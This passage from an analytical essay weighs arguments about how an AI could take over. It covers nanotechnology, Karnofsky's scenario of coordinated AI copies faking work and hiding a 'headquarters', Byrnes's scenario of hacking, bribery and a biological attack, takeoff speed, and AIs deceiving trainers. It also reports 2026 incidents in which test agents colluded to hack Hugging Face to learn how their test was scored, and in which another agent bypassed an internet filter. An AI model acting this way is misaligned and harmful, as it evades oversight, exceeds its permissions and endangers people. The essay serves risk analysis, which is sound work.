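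Others thought this misread the warning. In their version, Alice believes that someone on board wants to sink the ship, and she mentioned the boilers only because people kept asking how anyone could do it. One of them cast the saboteur as MacGyver, the television hero who can improvise his way out of anything. A passenger who put the chance of disaster at 56.4 per cent would not change that estimate after reading a careful essay about boilers, because MacGyver would use another method.

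The first reader wanted a small but nonzero change. If people listed the ten clearest ways for MacGyver to sink the ship and all ten turned out impossible, everyone would relax somewhat, so ruling out one should have some effect.

How much effect depends on the alternatives. Suppose an AI has two independent ways to take over, one using nanotechnology and one not. The chance that at least one of them works is:

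| Chance that nanotechnology works | If the other route works half the time | If the other route works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 0% | 50% | 90% |

Ruling out nanotechnology removes a third of the danger if the other route has a 50% chance of working, but if that route nearly always works, the dispute about diamond nanotechnology hardly matters. Critics usually make nanotechnology less likely without ruling it out, as in the middle row, so the danger falls by even less.

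The table holds only if the two routes fail for unrelated reasons, and they may not. If nanotechnology fails because the chemistry doesn't work, the AI can try something else. If it fails because people notice any project that takes years and involves thousands of helpers, many of the alternatives fail too. titotal made both kinds of argument, and the second is the more serious objection to Yudkowsky's view.

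In 2013, a commenter on *For FAI* argued that nanotechnology was one of a dozen technologies an AI might use, and that at least one of them would probably work. If twelve independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 46 per cent. But someone would still have to name the other eleven and show that they don't share a weakness.

*For FAI* is more concerned with what a bad example does to the audience. It describes its writer's nervousness about showing colleagues anything on AI risk that mentioned nanobots, and says the writer would have dismissed the whole subject if nanobots had come up first. People still disagree about how to present AI risk. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, contrasts cautious campaigners, who want to stay on good terms with universities and governments, with MIRI, which thinks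 the public has had enough of cautious language. He writes that each side sincerely believes its message and also happens to think it is better publicity.

Another LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky denies needing nanotechnology that works on the first try, but offers an example of it whenever people press him for details. A third said Yudkowsky might find the idea hard to give up because easy nanotechnology would let an AI make its own computing hardware without mines, factories and supply chains, so it could kill everyone without warning or visible preparation. Without easy nanotechnology, people could still lose to an AI, but probably not in a world that looked normal the day before.

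### Taking over by ordinary means

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, argues that AIs could defeat humanity through their numbers, even without superintelligence. He imagines AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more.

Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it. If training took 10³⁰ operations, for example, and one copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same amount of computation could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies for an AI built around 2036. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer.

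Even if each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power because it had to reason at length before acting, there would still be about three million copies, more than the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

Karnofsky expects such AIs to mostly behave well while companies give them more work and more control over machinery. To be safe from shutdown, they would need what he calls a headquarters. This could be computers on property that human allies officially own, or a company's own servers, where the AIs would fake signs that they were doing their jobs. He compares the outcome to a revolution, in which people avoid doomed attacks on the government and wait for a chance to act together.

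The essay sets aside why AIs would want this and makes the large assumption that they would all cooperate against people. A government facing a revolution usually has informers, and a company could pay or train some of its AIs to report the others. Karnofsky responds to the hope that rival AIs would keep each other in check by arguing that only the total strength of AIs and humans matters if the AIs are willing to work together. He is right, but his argument then depends mainly on whether they would be willing.

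A critic on the EA Forum doubted that anybody could put hundreds of millions of AI copies to work within a year, or that the copies would be equally useful in every industry. The critic still found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible, and didn't think it depended on having so many copies.

Paul Christiano also thinks the nanotechnology story is very unlikely, but because of timing rather than chemistry. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that before any AI can build such weapons, other AIs will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have transformed human research. He compares Yudkowsky's stories to what would happen if someone magically handed you an extraordinarily powerful AI today. A LessWrong commenter similarly argues that a weapon based on much more advanced technology should be expected to face the defences of its own time, not today's.

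Christiano thinks there is a good chance of an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. Letting AI control robot weapons might speed this up, though he guesses by less than a year. He rejects the nanotechnology and the single runaway AI, but still takes a similarly sudden ending seriously.

Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like AI that needs little hardware, and has argued in comments on LessWrong that it wouldn't need exotic nanotechnology either. He thinks that within days or weeks it could earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers and copy itself onto many of them. In his view, it could also hire, bribe, threaten or trick people to get them to block rival AIs and help with a biological attack.

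The reader he was answering pointed out that killing everyone would also kill the people who keep the electricity on. Power grids would fail within days, and the AI's robots would break down within weeks or months for lack of parts.

Byrnes replied by imagining that everyone suddenly died and left behind one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last about thirty years and chips can last for decades, so the AI would have time to collect more of both from houses and data centres and to build more robots from scrap. If it could double its robots every six months, it would have a million in less than ten years. The reader accepted that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild industry in this way, though painfully and slowly.

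The thought experiment is a good answer to the claim that an AI could never survive without us. But it assumes that everyone is already dead, and killing everyone is the hardest part of the plan. If even a few million people survived, they could easily destroy two robots and a solar panel. An AI would be safer if it waited until it had thousands of robots and its own power stations, and people would have to build most of them.

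The reader concluded, roughly, that the difficult part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that people stop mattering, and that this takes time in which people could still catch the AI. Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't do what Joseph Stalin did, since Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence. The reader answered that Stalin was patient, already held a powerful office, and took over a working state instead of building one. A successful AI takeover would probably look like that too.

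None of these routes requires an AI to assemble anything atom by atom. But either people must first give AI a large role in the economy, or the AI must survive on whatever remains of the economy afterward. Anyone who fears AI because of these routes can therefore accept nearly everything titotal says about nanotechnology, but should expect a period of visible change before the catastrophe.

### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

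Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had much the same argument about speed in 2025. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk* and is herself worried about superintelligence, focused her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), on the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test."

This is the same idea as the "first critical try" in *AGI ruin*. Collier thinks it assumes that a superintelligence will be so unlike today's AI that studying today's AI can't teach us anything useful. If progress is continuous, even if fast, she expects people to get more than one try. She was baffled that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction and never defends it. She also recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, whereas language models have spent years in between.

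Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that he had learned from the book how little its argument depends on a fast takeoff. He listed the argument's steps: superintelligence is possible, today's methods produce minds nobody understands, training can't reliably make those minds care about people, and almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. None of these steps depends on how fast AI improves. He added that the story in the middle of the book is deliberately about an AI that can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only long after people have lost control.

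Collier had read the same chapters as a story of fast takeoff. Commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it was inaccurate. But she still thought the book's story makes sense only with a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first general AI and the systems before it.

Harms seems to be talking about what happens after a dangerous AI exists, and Collier about how far that AI is ahead of its makers' previous model. An AI could be much more capable than its predecessor and then hardly improve at all. If each model were only slightly more capable than the last, the one before the dangerous AI would probably have tried something similar and failed, and its makers would know what to look for.

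Apart from his point about self-improvement, Harms answers that the first AI strong enough to succeed may also be the first to try. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Christiano in 2021. Harms finds it hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble the models before it, and says this uncertainty makes him more worried.

He also compares superintelligence to a newly discovered asteroid heading for Earth. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft from earlier missions, and all of it is relevant, but they still get only one attempt because everyone dies if it fails. So Collier was wrong to say that having one shot implies that today's research is useless.

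But the comparison also suggests why Collier's worry has some merit. The more engineers have learned from earlier missions, the less frightening the asteroid is. Engineers who had already deflected fifty smaller asteroids would be much more confident than engineers who had only launched satellites, though each group would still have one attempt at this asteroid. If progress in AI is gradual, researchers may be closer to the first group.

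The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book critically. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that hardly anyone could be more than 90 per cent sure that everything that has to go right will, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. MacAskill answered that he had been arguing against the book, and that the book isn't about a 10 per cent chance. He also denied thinking that all will be well as long as AI continues on present trends, and said he had written in favour of slowing an intelligence explosion.

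Someone who expects gradual progress can consistently put the risk at 10 or 30 per cent and think it the most important problem in the world. They will find it much harder to justify being nearly certain that everyone will die, because they would also have to be nearly certain that people will waste every chance to learn. Harms and Yudkowsky believe something close to this, but they need to argue for it from the difficulty of alignment and the incompetence of institutions.

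Collier thinks the details matter because people base policies on them. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring, while companies train leading models on tens of thousands. Harms replies that eight such chips cost over $200,000 and that few people keep them at home. A limit that low makes sense if an AI could reach superintelligence on a small machine by rewriting its own code. If the danger comes only from the largest data centres, as most gradualists expect, governments could set the limit far higher.

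### What more time would buy

Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that alignment has to work on the first attempt that really matters with the claim that people can't learn from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but not the second, and Harms agrees with him on both. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weak AIs will apply to stronger ones.

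Suppose that an AI could have any of ten dangerous flaws, and that a weaker model has an 80 per cent chance of revealing each one in time to fix it. With only one weaker model to study, researchers would find all ten flaws about 11 per cent of the time. With three such models, each giving an independent 80 per cent chance, they would find all ten about 92 per cent of the time. A slower takeoff that gave researchers more models to study would therefore help a lot. But if one of the flaws appears only in an AI that is strong enough to win, the chance of finding all ten is zero, however many weaker models people study.

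Defenders therefore doubt that extra time is enough, because they expect some flaws of this last kind, such as an AI behaving well until it can win. Christiano replies that researchers don't have to wait for such behaviour to arise by itself. They can deliberately study, in weaker systems, how an AI might learn to deceive its trainers by looking obedient. If they solve that problem, they can observe the other problems. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, because companies keep training their models to do impressive things, which would favour an AI that showed its full ability over one that held back.

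This last argument works well for abilities that companies want, such as designing a molecule, but much less well for abilities they don't look for. No company rewards its model for being able to escape, for example. An AI can also show all its skill at chemistry without revealing what it would do if nothing constrained it.

Slower progress would also give people weaker AIs to help with alignment. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it will also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. But if AI speeds up alignment and the work toward superintelligence equally, whichever would have finished first still does. Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and superintelligence needs five. If AI makes both go four times as fast, alignment will take two and a half years and superintelligence fifteen months. For alignment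 to be ready in time, AI would have to speed it up at least twice as much as it speeds up the work toward superintelligence, or people would have to use the warning to stop and wait.

Christiano grants that help from AI doesn't make the problem go away, but he thinks it defeats the claim that self-improvement must bring the world into danger too quickly for anyone to respond. He also argues that people could check the AI's proposals, because in almost every field checking an idea is far easier than coming up with it. Checking does work for much of alignment research, including any proposal that researchers can test on a small model. It works less well for finding out whether an AI will still behave once nobody can stop it, which is what researchers most want to know.

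Having several AIs of similar strength might help too, if some of them guarded against the others. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out a world with many superhuman AIs, but they suggest thousands of them could wait for the same "calculated day" to act. As with Karnofsky's copies, having many AIs protects people only if some of the AIs are on people's side.

Christiano is almost as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about whether people would use the extra time a slower takeoff would give them. He doesn't expect a clear alarm that everyone agrees on, and thinks the world could easily respond to the danger in a useless way. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to the challenge, and its handling of COVID lowered his confidence. He also expects that once AI has a large effect on the world, the world will become unrecognisable within years, and possibly only months. Yudkowsky similarly writes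 in *AGI ruin* that events don't naturally keep to a timescale that makes it easy for people to react.

A slow takeoff has its own danger. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would need them less and less as AI took over those roles. People could permanently lose their influence without any AI attacking them, and without any event dramatic enough to warn them.

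### The warnings of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the argument about warnings. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026.

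METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) then examined what the agents had been doing. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

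Similarly, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet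 curbs* (September 2026).

Gradualists can cite much of this in their favor. AIs that were nowhere near able to take over the world did alarming things on real computers, and people caught them. The agents left a written record that outside investigators could read. The companies then gave up valuable training time, which they would hardly have done in response to a theoretical argument. Harms had written in 2025 that AI developers were seeing a steady trickle of red flags, none blatant enough to make most of them change course. In 2026, the red flags were blatant enough that companies stopped some training, at least for a while.

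Defenders of the darker view can point to what happened next. Two weeks is about a tenth of the recent doubling time of AI's time horizons, so even a complete halt of that length would hardly slow progress. In early September, between its two pauses, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its own "critical" level for hacking ability. The incident of 20 September came after the company was supposed to have learned from the events of July. More capable models also did not always behave better. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that a pre-release Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3 per cent.

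The Hugging Face attack also bears on Karnofsky's assumption that AIs would cooperate. Hundreds of agents worked together without permission, which makes the assumption look less far-fetched than it did in 2022. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part, and those that did were trying to get information about a test, not power.

Catching 700 agents that were trying to get better scores is weak evidence that people would catch an AI trying to take over. An agent trying to get a better score has to act before the test ends, even if somebody is likely to notice, while an AI planning a takeover could wait for years. Nobody can count the incidents that people missed, either.

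One LessWrong commenter sees only three ways for things to turn out well, one of which is an incident terrifying enough to produce worldwide treaties backed by military force. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of that. In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on safety controls, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI has said it will resume the training it paused only when it is confident in its additional safeguards, which it will judge for itself.
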